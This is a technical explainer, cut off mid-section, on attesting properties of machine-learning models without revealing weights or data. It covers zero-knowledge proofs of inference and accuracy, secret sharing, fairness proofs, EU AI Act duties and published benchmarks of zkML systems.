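# Attesting properties of machine-learning models without revealing weights or data: cryptographic and ML-based approaches

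## What is attested and what must stay secret

In machine learning, property attestation is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a model or its training data has a stated property, without revealing the confidential material behind the claim. The prover makes the claim and is usually the company that trained the model or runs it as a service. The verifier is the party that needs convincing, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer. The confidential material can include the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned from that data that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Privacy law may forbid the company to share the training data, which may include medical files or bank records, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for it.

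Cryptographic methods prove the claim and keep the rest secret, but proving a computation takes far more computing than running it. ML-based methods use weights, training records or answers to estimate whether the claim is likely to be true. They need much less computing than cryptographic methods but are sometimes wrong.

Attestation comes from trusted computing, the branch of computer security in which hardware produces signed evidence about the software on a machine. Its basic tool, remote attestation, gives a distant party a signed hash of the running program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the program changes. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* traces the next step to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble on property-based attestation, in which the machine's owner proves that the machine meets a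 security requirement without revealing its exact software and hardware. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models and their training data.

### Prover against verifier

The prover wants to pass the check, and the verifier wants only provers that have the property to pass, even if others try to cheat. The verifier may also want to learn more than the agreed result. Duddu and colleagues treat it as semi-honest, meaning that it follows the procedure but studies whatever it receives for clues about the training data. Because an honest prover also wants the check to succeed, the two are not complete adversaries, so the researchers think it reasonable for the prover to show the verifier the weights and hide only the data. A company that sells access to its model would be unlikely to agree, because its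 weights are secret too.

Handing over the training data does not prove what a model was trained on, because a dishonest prover can supply a well-balanced dataset that it never used. Disclosure also faces legal and commercial obstacles. A trusted intermediary works somewhat better. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, lets providers send a model to a certifier, which computes a score and signs it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, object that this works only for what the certifier can compute, which leaves out the training method, whether a particular answer came from the certified model, and datasets that the provider may not show even to the certifier.

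### Four kinds of claim

Claims about training data concern its make-up: the share of one group, say, or the share of women among the records labelled "high income". Claims about the training process state that a given model came out of a given procedure on a given dataset, and the evidence for such a claim is a proof of training. Claims about behaviour report a score on an audit set, the inputs on which the verifier has the model evaluated. The score may be accuracy, or a fairness measure such as demographic parity, the gap

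|P(M(X) = 0 | S = 0) − P(M(X) = 0 | S = 1)|

between the rates at which the model M puts members of two groups (S = 0 and S = 1) into class 0. Claims about a single answer tie one output to one input and one model.

Companies already publish many such claims, which readers must take on trust, in "datasheets" that describe the data and "model cards" that describe the training and behaviour. The *LAMINATOR* paper adds "inference cards" for single answers. Its system, Laminator, backs all these cards with signatures from trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can sign statements about the code they ran. No computation can establish where a dataset came from or whether it suits a purpose, so a person or an institution has to certify those claims.

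As an example, a lender has trained a classifier that uses age, education and similar entries to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers in this field often use such a model because a public dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census suits the task. The lender makes three claims.

| Claim | Kind | What the lender hides | What the verifier also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
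| Balance: about half the training records are of women | Training data | The records | Evidence that the model learned from these records |
| Accuracy: the model is right for at least 85% of new applicants | Behaviour | The weights | An audit set that resembles new applicants |
| Serving: customers get their answers from the model that the verifier checked | Single answer | The weights | A fixed reference to the checked model |

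The 85% threshold is invented. In the Laminator experiments, a network with 12,290 weights reached 78.33% on the census data and one with 308,482 weights reached 81.09%.

The entries in the last column matter as much as the claims. Proving that a dataset is balanced shows nothing about a model trained on a different one, so the balance claim also needs a proof of training on that dataset. Similarly, a customer gains little from knowing which model produced an answer if nobody has established how good that model is.

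### What a good procedure has to achieve

Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for attesting properties of training data:

- Confidentiality: neither the verifier nor anyone else learns anything further about the training data.
- Effectiveness: the procedure recognises whether the data meet the requirement, with acceptably few errors in either direction.
- Adversarial robustness: wrong acceptances stay acceptably rare even when the prover misbehaves.
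- Efficiency: the computation and the communication stay affordable.

Robustness concerns only wrong acceptances, since a prover gains nothing by causing its own rejection. The *LAMINATOR* paper keeps efficiency and adds scalability (the capacity to serve many provers and verifiers) and versatility (the same machinery covers many properties and takes on new ones with little effort).

These demands conflict. Any number of verifiers can check the same zero-knowledge proof, but producing it takes a lot of computation, and some properties are hard to express in the form that the proof system needs. Duddu and colleagues' implementation of secure multi-party computation requires retraining the model for each attestation. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, states that existing approaches do not achieve efficiency, scalability, versatility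 and security together.

### Commitments, proofs and shares

A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A common way to make one is to hash the secret together with a random number. If w stands for the lender's weights, r for the random number and H for the hash function, the lender publishes

c = H(w, r).

The commitment is binding, because the lender cannot feasibly find different weights that give the same c. It is also hiding, because an outsider can learn nothing useful about w from c. Laminator refers to models and datasets by plain hashes, without r. A plain hash is just as binding, but anyone who can guess the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. Including the random number r in the commitment prevents this. Once c is public, the serving claim is precisely that each answer was computed with the weights committed to in c.

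A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the accuracy claim, the statement would be: "I know weights w and a number r such that c = H(w, r), and the model with weights w classifies at least 85% of this audit set correctly."

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the prover can get it accepted only with negligible probability.
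- Zero knowledge: whatever the verifier sees during the proof, it could have produced by itself without the secret, knowing only that the statement is true. The exchange therefore cannot have taught it anything else.

Soundness usually comes from random challenges. The prover commits to the intermediate steps of a computation, and the verifier picks at random which to inspect. If a cheating prover survives one round with probability 1/2, it survives 40 independent rounds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. Many systems replace the verifier's random picks with a hash of the prover's messages, which makes the proof a single file that anyone can check later without talking to the prover.

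Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. Duddu and colleagues use the form x = x₁ + x₂ mod Q, where "mod Q" means keeping the remainder after division by Q. Suppose Q = 100, so that only the last two digits count, and 47 records in one of the lender's files are of women. The lender draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and sends it to server A. Server B gets 65, because 82 + 65 = 147, which leaves 47. Either number alone is consistent with any count from 0 to 99. A second file contains 30 women, and the lender splits that count into 91 for server A and 39 for server B. Server A adds its two numbers and gets 173, which leaves 73. Server B gets 104, which leaves 4. The correct total is 73 + 4 = 77, although neither server received 47, 30 or 77.

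This is the simplest case of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result on private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Addition adds almost no overhead, but multiplications and comparisons require the servers to exchange messages, and training a model involves a great many of these operations.

The protection also depends on who holds the shares. If the prover and verifier each held one share of the verdict, a cheating prover could reverse the outcome by altering its share. Some protocols withstand this but have higher overhead. Duddu and colleagues instead give the shares to two outside servers and assume that the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

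### False acceptance and false rejection

An ML-based check can wrongly accept or reject a prover. Its false acceptance rate is the share it accepts among provers without the property, and its false rejection rate is the share it rejects among provers with the property. Most checks compare a score with a threshold, so the verifier can move the threshold to lower one rate, but this raises the other. Duddu and colleagues fix one rate at 5% and measure the other. They also report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates when the threshold is set to make them equal.

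How far a verifier can trust an acceptance depends on how common the property is, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose 1,000 lenders apply, 900 of them have balanced data, and both error rates are 5%. The check accepts 855 lenders with balanced data and 5 without, which most regulators could probably tolerate. If only 100 have balanced data, it accepts 95 lenders with balanced data and 45 without, so nearly a third of the accepted lenders have unbalanced data.

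### Hardness assumptions and observed regularities

Soundness differs from a very low false acceptance rate because it covers every strategy available to a cheating prover with limited computing power, including strategies nobody has thought of yet. A false acceptance rate is a frequency measured on models trained for the test, so it applies to new provers only to the extent that their models resemble those.

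The difference arises because cryptographic checks rely on mathematical hardness assumptions, whereas ML-based checks rely on observed regularities in trained models. A hardness assumption, for example that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash in any feasible time, is a conjecture and could be false, but it doesn't depend on the lender, its data or the design of its network. Property inference, an ML-based check, estimates a statistic of the training data, such as the share of women, from the trained model. It works to the extent that the statistic leaves a recognisable trace in the weights. The trace may be faint for some datasets, and a prover who knows what the verifier looks for can try to fake it.

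Asokan describes the ML-based methods as "error-prone and not robust" and the cryptographic ones as inefficient, citing a proof of training that takes about 15 minutes per iteration (one of the many small updates that make up training). The two families are a little less distinct than this suggests, because the two-server protocol is cryptographic but its guarantee fails if the two operators collude, and no theorem rules out collusion.

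### What the law requires

In the European Union, the relevant rule is Article 10(3) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also have appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. The article sets no figure. A lender whose applicants are mostly men might satisfy it with data that is not split evenly between men and women, so the balance claim is only one possible reading of the duty.

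Whether the rule applies to the lender depends on the classifier's purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a system as high-risk if it scores a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. The page excludes systems that sort customers for marketing, as long as they play no part in assessing creditworthiness.

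Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, Article 10 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. If a private lender's credit-scoring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, Article 10 applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

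Article 10 prescribes no technical mechanism, cryptographic or otherwise, for showing compliance, and European regulators don't have to rely on one. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities get full access to the training, validation and testing data, so far as their tasks require it. To get source code, an authority must give reasons, need the code to assess conformity, and have already exhausted the checks based on data and documentation or found them insufficient. Confidentiality duties cover whatever the authority receives. Article 74 gives no such access to a bank that wants to license the lender's classifier, or to an outside auditor working for that bank.

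## Proving what a hidden model does with zero-knowledge proofs

The lender can still offer such a bank a zero-knowledge proof about what the classifier does. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable inference, which shows that one answer came from a committed model, from verifiable testing, which shows that a score such as accuracy came from running a committed model on a declared test set. Both work by proving forward passes, the computations that turn an input into an output. In each layer, the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function.

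### From weights to equations

Weights are usually fractions such as 0.37, but proof systems work with whole numbers. The prover therefore multiplies every weight and input by a fixed scale and drops any remaining decimals. With a scale of 100, the weight 0.37 becomes 37 and the input 1.5 becomes 150. Their product, 5,550, has been scaled twice, so the prover divides it by 100 and keeps 55, which stands for 0.55 instead of the exact 0.555. The prover proves the division by showing that 5,550 = 100 × 55 + 50 and that the remainder, 50, is between 0 and 99.

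This rounding changes the model, and the proof covers only the rounded version. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. Its top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. A verifier should therefore ask for the integer version's score. The lender also has to serve its customers that version for the proof to apply to the model they use.

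Next, the prover commits to the integers. Systems for large models mostly use a polynomial commitment, because with the hash commitment c = H(w, r) the prover would also have to prove the hashing, which takes a lot of computation. A polynomial commitment treats the weights as values of a polynomial and lets the prover show the polynomial's value at one chosen point without revealing the rest. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a random term to each committed row of weights to prevent guessing, as r does in the hash commitment. The prover makes this commitment once per model and reuses it in later proofs.

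The prover then writes the forward pass as equations over a finite field. For present purposes, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and all arithmetic is mod p. Negative numbers fit in as well, with −1 becoming p − 1. A neuron with weights wᵢ, inputs xᵢ and output y contributes the equation

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ (mod p).

Cryptographers call the prover's secret values the witness. Here they comprise the weights and every intermediate result.

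Because only remainders are kept, a dishonest prover could swap one result for another with the same remainder. If p were 101, for example, 150 and 49 would count as equal. In systems that use a prime near 2²⁵⁵, real values never come close to p. Solberg uses a prime near 2³¹ because numbers of that size fit into one machine word, which makes the prover faster, but the sum of a single long row of 8-bit products can already reach 2²⁹. *Sable* therefore bounds both sides of each equation to keep them below p. Such bounds are worth checking for when judging any system with a small prime.

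### Sumcheck on four products

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a forward pass, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. Sumcheck, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 2, 3 and 5 and receives inputs 2, 3, 4 and 6. The prover claims that

1·2 + 2·3 + 3·4 + 5·6 = 50.

Both sides number the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 and find the polynomials that take the right values there:

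W(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + ab for the weights,

V(a, b) = 2 + 2a + b + ab for the inputs.

For example, W(1, 0) = 3, the third weight. The polynomials also have values at points such as (2, 3), where the original lists have no entries, and the verifier uses these points to catch a cheating prover. This example uses p = 10,007 so that no number below exceeds it.

1. The prover leaves a open, adds the products for b = 0 and b = 1, and sends g₁(a) = 8 + 21a + 13a². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 8 + 42 = 50.
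2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 2, and computes g₁(2) = 102. The prover must now justify 102.
3. The prover sends g₂(b) = W(2, b) · V(2, b) = 30 + 33b + 9b². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 30 + 72 = 102.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 3, and computes g₂(3) = 210.
5. The verifier checks that W(2, 3) · V(2, 3) = 14 · 15 = 210. It works out the 15 from the inputs. For the 14, the prover opens its commitment to the weights at the point (2, 3).

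Now suppose the prover falsely claims 51. The honest g₁ would fail the first check, so the prover might send 8 + 22a + 13a² instead. At a = 2 this gives 104, but the true value is 102, so the prover must defend another false value in the next round. The cheating goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so over two rounds the chance of this is at most 4 in 10,007. In general it is at most μn/p for n rounds and polynomials of degree μ. With a prime p near 2²⁵⁵ and 23 rounds, Liang and colleagues put it below 2⁻²⁴⁸.

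A sum of 2ⁿ products takes n rounds, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds. In each round the verifier handles three coefficients. The prover still has to process all the products. In the example, the coefficients 8, 21 and 13 and the value 14 depend on the weights, so a verifier who collected enough of these numbers could solve for the weights. A zero-knowledge version masks the coefficients with random numbers and proves the last equation without revealing the value 14.

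The prover doesn't repeat this for every entry of a matrix. If X holds a layer's inputs, W its weights and Y = XW the results, their polynomials satisfy

Y(u, v) = Σ X(u, b) · W(b, v),

where b runs over the dimension that the two matrices share. The verifier picks u and v at random, and one sumcheck then covers the whole product, because a Y with even one wrong entry would almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point.

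### Lookup tables for the nonlinear steps

Field equations contain only additions and multiplications, which suits matrix operations but not the functions applied between them. ReLU, one of the simplest of these functions, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), the equations for such functions can become so numerous that they account for most of the proof's computation. The proof system it presents belongs to a line of work that instead uses a public table of all permitted inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair the model used appears in the table.

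For inputs from −2 to 2, the ReLU table has the rows (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Say a layer applied ReLU to −1, 2 and 2. The prover first commits to the pairs it used and to the number of times it used each row. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and both sides fold each pair into a single number, input + 10 × output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22, and the layer's pairs become −1, 22 and 22. For a second random number β, the prover shows that

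1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table row, multiplied by its count. If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, that pair would fold to 9 and add the term 1/(β + 9) to the left side. No table row produces this term, so the equation would fail for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove them.

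The verifier must compute the table itself, because a prover who could choose the table could choose the function. The number of lookups in one such equation must also stay below p, because a false term repeated p times adds up to zero in the field. Solberg's longest run needs about 700 billion lookups and its p is about 2.1 billion, so *Sable* divides the lookups into batches.

Softmax needs more than one lookup per number. It turns a row of scores z₁, …, zₖ into positive weights that add up to 1:

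softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

A table of exponentials for every possible score would be very large. Liang and colleagues split the score into digits instead, as in exp(−3.27) = exp(−3) × exp(−0.2) × exp(−0.07). In this example, three tables of ten rows replace one table of a thousand. The prover looks up the exponential for each digit and proves that it multiplied them correctly. Division is easier, since a prover can show that a/b = c by showing that a = b × c.

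Tables reduce accuracy only slightly if they are fine enough. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables with 65,536 rows and measured the effect on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity changed by less than 0.0001, the limit of the measurement, in six combinations of model and dataset.

### How the verifier checks the whole model

The verifier begins with the claimed output and works backwards. At each layer, sumcheck and lookups turn a claim about the layer's output into claims about its input and its weights. That input is the output of the layer below, so the same step applies again. At the first layer, the verifier checks the remaining claim about the input against the actual input, which it knows. The prover proves the claims about weights by opening the commitment. A prover who lies about the output has to get a false claim past at least one of these checks.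 Liang and colleagues estimate the total chance of this at about 2⁻¹²⁷ for a model with just over a billion weights, assuming that the commitment scheme is secure.

The verifier never runs the model or sees the weights, but it usually learns the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), many systems reveal the architecture, and proofs that hide it take more computation because the prover can't use shortcuts designed for a particular architecture.

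### Why proving costs more than running

In Solberg's measurements, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens on the integer model. This overhead is low for the field. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead of succinct proofs at 1,000 times or more.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) traces the proving overhead to several causes. AI chips are very fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use field elements, which have 31 to 64 bits in recent systems and about 256 bits in systems built on elliptic curves. Multiplying two 256-bit elements takes many smaller multiplications. Until very recently, provers also didn't use the matrix units of graphics processors (GPUs).

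The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, whereas a computer that only runs the model can discard each one after use. For 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers, about 18 times the number of weights in the model. The prover has to encode and hash all of them or combine them in elliptic-curve operations. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) coefficients. The data also doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so *Sable* holds one layer at a time and recomputes some values instead of storing them.

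Softmax takes up most of the proving time in some systems. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the attention step computes a score for each pair of tokens in each of several parallel "heads". With 32 heads and 512 tokens, there are 32 × 512 × 512, or about 8.4 million, scores in every layer, and softmax needs several lookups and multiplications for each. In the benchmarks of Liang and colleagues, softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time at this length. All the matrix products with weights together take only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, because sumcheck handles them efficiently.

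The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so one long sequence takes longer to prove than several shorter ones with the same total length. In Solberg's timings, *Sable* proves four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but takes 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens.

Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the main bottleneck, which is not always softmax, depends on the proof system and the input length. When they proved steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the time to open the commitment to the weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens, so it accounts for a larger share of proving time on short inputs.

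### From image classifiers to 400 billion weights

Early systems proved the outputs of image classifiers. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) presented a sumcheck protocol for convolutions, the operation these classifiers use to scan an image. Proving one classification by VGG16, a network with 15 million weights, took 88.3 seconds. The proof was 341 kilobytes and took 59 milliseconds to verify.

Researchers next produced proofs for language models, at first with compilers that translate any network into equations. One such compiler, ZKML, needed 67 minutes on a 32-thread processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a proof designed for language models, meant to catch providers who secretly serve a smaller model to save money. It takes 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, also with 32 threads,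 about 180 times as fast as ZKML.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) moved proof generation to a GPU and added a specialized cryptographic argument for attention. Anchuri and colleagues report that proving one inference by Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, takes 388.3 seconds and checking the proof takes 2.36 seconds. At 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, zkLLM takes 803 seconds. These times are too long for a live chat service, but an auditor who needs a few dozen proofs could accept them.

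Wang's NanoZK limits the memory each machine needs by proving each layer separately and linking the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers. Several machines can then work in parallel, and none has to hold the whole model. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds. At a width of 256, the job ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. GPT-2 has a width of 768, and the figure of 68 seconds per layer for it is a projection that assumes a GPU would speed up the main operation 15 to 30 times. The projected time for all 12 layers is about 14 minutes in sequence or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs, and checking the proofs in sequence would take about 6 minutes. zkGPT took a measured 21.8 seconds for a model of that size, so NanoZK's advantages are its small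 proofs and the option of rechecking single layers.

Later in 2026, the models became much larger. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on one GPU for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights. It calls these alpha results and limits inputs to 16,000 tokens for now, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Solberg's *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. It takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, although part of the gain may come from newer hardware and from leaving out zero knowledge.

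*Sable* as it stands is unsuitable for a prover with secret weights, because each proof reveals some values that depend on them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal the weights. The system is meant for open models, where customers want to know that a provider is running the model it advertises.

The largest model whose computation anyone has proved appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights. Solberg describes the system used, FlashProve, built by the AI company Anthropic. FlashProve hides the weights, and its makers have proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On one GPU, it handles about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", a model that divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them for each token. It uses 16.15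 billion weights per token, so the proof covers about 25 times less arithmetic than if it used all its weights.

FlashProve's default proof also covers less than a *Sable* proof. It shows that the first token after the given text was the model's top choice, while a *Sable* proof covers every token of a reply, the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. An optional setting in FlashProve checks all tokens of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve's commitment to the weights protects them for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by using fresh masks in each proof for everything that depends on the weights. Its prover doesn't read experts that a text doesn't use, but it stores about 32 bytes per weight, which would be nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

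The table gives the published costs. The machines, security levels and input lengths differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System and model | Input | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, VGG16 (15 million weights) | 1 image | 88.3 s | 0.06 s | 341 kB | Liu, Xie and Zhang |
| ZKML, GPT-2 | 1 inference | 67 min | not given | 7.8 kB | Wang |
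| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 1 inference | 21.8 s | not given | 101 kB | Wang |
| NanoZK, one layer of width 128 | 1 inference | 94.2 s | about 1.8 s | 5.7 kB | Wang |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 1 inference | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB | Anchuri and colleagues |
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | not given | under 200 kB | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 512 tokens | 41–59 s (summed) | 0.41–0.43 s | 17–20 MiB | Liang and colleagues |
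| zkLLMPoT, 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 s (summed) | under 0.5 s | not given | Liang and colleagues |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | per token | 0.019 s | not given | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B (weights not hidden) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights) | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each in batches of 24 | not given | 18.8 MB | Solberg |

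The newest systems have much faster provers but much larger proofs. zkLLM's proof is small enough to email, while *Sable*'s is as large as a short video. Proof size hardly matters to an auditor who checks a few proofs, but it does matter to a customer who wants one with every answer.

### Proving the loss on sequences that an auditor picks

Most of these systems let a customer check whether a given reply came from the advertised model. A regulator is more likely to ask how good the model is. Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT for this purpose in October 2026. It proves a model's loss on a set of texts. The loss is the sum, over all the tokens the model has to predict, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

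1. The auditor fixes the measure, for example the loss, and the range of values it will accept. The trainer translates the architecture and the measure into equations.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences and send them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on the sequences, obtains the value v, and commits to v and to all intermediate results.
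5. The trainer proves layer by layer, from the output back to the input, that v is correct.
6. The auditor accepts if all checks pass and v lies in the agreed range.

The order of steps 2 and 3 keeps the trainer from fitting the weights to the test. Liang and colleagues assume a semi-honest auditor and a trainer who may cheat in any way that limited computing power allows. The auditor learns v but nothing else about the weights or the training data.

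An acceptance range is useful only if good and bad models differ by more than the rounding error. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which additional training on biomedical texts lowered the loss per token on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. That gap is far larger than the rounding error of the integer format. For a new task, the auditor has to set the limits using separate calibration data.

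For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a sequence of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds and checking takes less than half a second. At 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Across 14 model configurations, proving time rises only 8.3-fold while the number of weights rises 104-fold. The trainer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models. This time grows in proportion to model size, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour at 13 billion.

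Liang and colleagues estimated these times without running complete proofs about real models. They benchmarked individual operations on a GPU, using matrices of the right dimensions filled with synthetic numbers, and added up the results according to how often each model performs each operation. For the nonlinear operations, they interpolated between measured sizes. The totals cover only the benchmarked operations and apply only to a GPU that nobody else is using; on a shared one, they saw slowdowns of up to 70 times. The estimates are good enough to show that an audit would take minutes, not weeks, but a trainer who has to promise a delivery date should time a full proof first.

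The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", which is misleading because the scheme proves one forward pass of the finished model and none of the training steps. The computation it requires therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took, and a trainer who had copied the weights would also pass. Proving the training itself takes far more computation.

### Accuracy and fairness as counts of proved answers

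The lender's accuracy claim works in much the same way. Suppose the bank's auditor selects 1,000 applicants whose true incomes it knows. For each applicant i, the lender proves a forward pass and sets cᵢ to 1 if the prediction is right and to 0 if it is wrong. It then proves that

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀ ≥ 850.

Finite fields have no "greater than" relation, so the lender subtracts 850 from the sum and uses a lookup table to show that the result is a whole number from 0 to 150. The individual predictions can stay hidden, in which case the auditor learns that the accuracy is at least 85%, but not the exact figure or which applicants the model got wrong. Liu, Xie and Zhang proved accuracy this way for VGG16 on 20 images.

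Proving time grows with the number of test cases. At 41 to 59 seconds per sequence, proving 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens would occupy one GPU for 11 to 16 hours, unless the prover saves time by handling several together. The lender would need to do this once per audit. Its serving claim, that customers get their answers from the checked model, requires more work because every answer needs its own proof.

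Fairness measures that compare groups need only a little more arithmetic. Suppose k₀ of the n₀ women and k₁ of the n₁ men in the audit set land in class 0, and the lender claims that the demographic parity gap is at most τ. To avoid fractions, it proves

|k₀n₁ − k₁n₀| ≤ τ · n₀ · n₁.

With 180 of 400 women and 240 of 600 men, the left side is 12,000. For τ = 0.1 the right side is 24,000, so the claim holds, and the true gap is 5 percentage points. A similar comparison is possible for a language model. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor can choose one set of sequences for each group and have the trainer prove the difference between its losses on the two sets, using the same committed weights.

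A lender can pass a fairness audit on an audit set and then use a different model for its customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures group fairness on the answers that customers actually received. The provider commits to its model and to the answers it gives. In a later audit, it proves that these answers are fair across groups, and proves the forward pass for a random sample of them. The sample size hardly depends on the number of customers, so the most compute-intensive part of the audit stays roughly constant as the service grows. *OATH* works with any classifier that outputs a score, if a zero-knowledge proof of its forward pass exists, and Franzese and colleagues applied it to networks with tens of millions of weights.

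A rejected applicant may care less about group averages than about whether the model would have decided differently had she been a man. *FairProof* (Yadav, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a certificate stating a distance within which no change to their data, including to sex or another protected attribute, alters the decision. Forward passes alone can't establish this, because the claim covers infinitely many possible applicants. But a network with ReLU functions divides the space of inputs into regions and follows a linear formula inside each one, so the provider can compute how far the applicant is from the nearest region boundary where the decision could change. It then proves in zero knowledge that it calculated this correctly on the committed weights. The method applies to small, fully connected networks like the lender's, and nobody has extended it to models the size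 of those in the table.

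## Proving how a model was trained with cryptography

The lender's claim about the balance of its training data concerns records that the finished classifier does not contain, so proofs of the classifier's forward passes cannot establish it. Duddu and colleagues split such a claim into two statements, that the training data have the property and that the model was trained on those data. A lender that proved only the first statement could count the women in one file and train the classifier on another.

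The first proof takes little computation. The lender commits to its file, adds up a column that holds 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and proves that the total lies in the agreed range. For the 48,842 census records, this takes 48,842 additions and a range check, plus the work of proving that the column comes from the committed file. Training takes far more arithmetic. A network with 12,290 weights, like the smaller one in the Laminator experiments, needs about 12,290 multiplications to process one record and roughly three times as many to learn from it. Training for 100 passes through the file therefore takes about 180 billion multiplications, or 3.7 million for each addition in the count.

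There are two cryptographic ways to produce the second proof. The lender can prove its training run in zero knowledge, or two outside servers can repeat the run on data that neither can read.

### What each training step adds to the proof

Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step, the network makes predictions for a batch of records (the forward pass), works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the backward pass), and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss (the update). Take a model with a single weight, w = 2, that predicts w · x. For a record with x = 3 and a true value of 5, it predicts 6. If the loss is the squared error and the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift, is 0.05, the step consists of four equations:

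- Prediction: p = w · x = 6
- Error: e = p − 5 = 1
- Gradient: g = 2 · e · x = 6
- New weight: w′ = w − 0.05 · g = 1.7

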